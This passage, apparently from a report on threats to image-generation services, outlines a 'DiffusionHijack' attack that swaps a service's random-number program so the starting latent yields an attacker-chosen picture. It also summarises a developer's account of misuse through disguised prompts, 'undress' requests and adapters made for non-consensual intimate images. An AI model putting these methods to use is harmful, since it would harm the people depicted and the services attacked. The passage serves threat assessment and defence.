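An attacker could also tamper with the software a service relies on. In *DiffusionHijack* (2026), the attacker replaces the program that generates random numbers, so the model starts from a latent calculated to produce a picture the attacker chose, whatever the user's prompt. This would be a denoising-time attack on a hosted model, but the attacker would first have to get the altered program onto the service's computers. An image filter could still block the result.

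Black Forest Labs describes misuse by simpler methods. Cinder's testers used direct requests, disguised wording and uploaded photographs, for example asking a model to undress a clothed person. None of this requires control over attention or starting noise. Black Forest Labs also mentions adapters made to produce intimate images without consent, which model-sharing websites are trying to remove. Those adapters change the model's weights, and once someone has made one, others can use it without knowing how it works.

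This is one developer's account of the threats it prepares for, not a count of incidents. The account can't rule out private use of denoising-time attacks, because someone who alters attention weights on a home computer leaves no record with any service.
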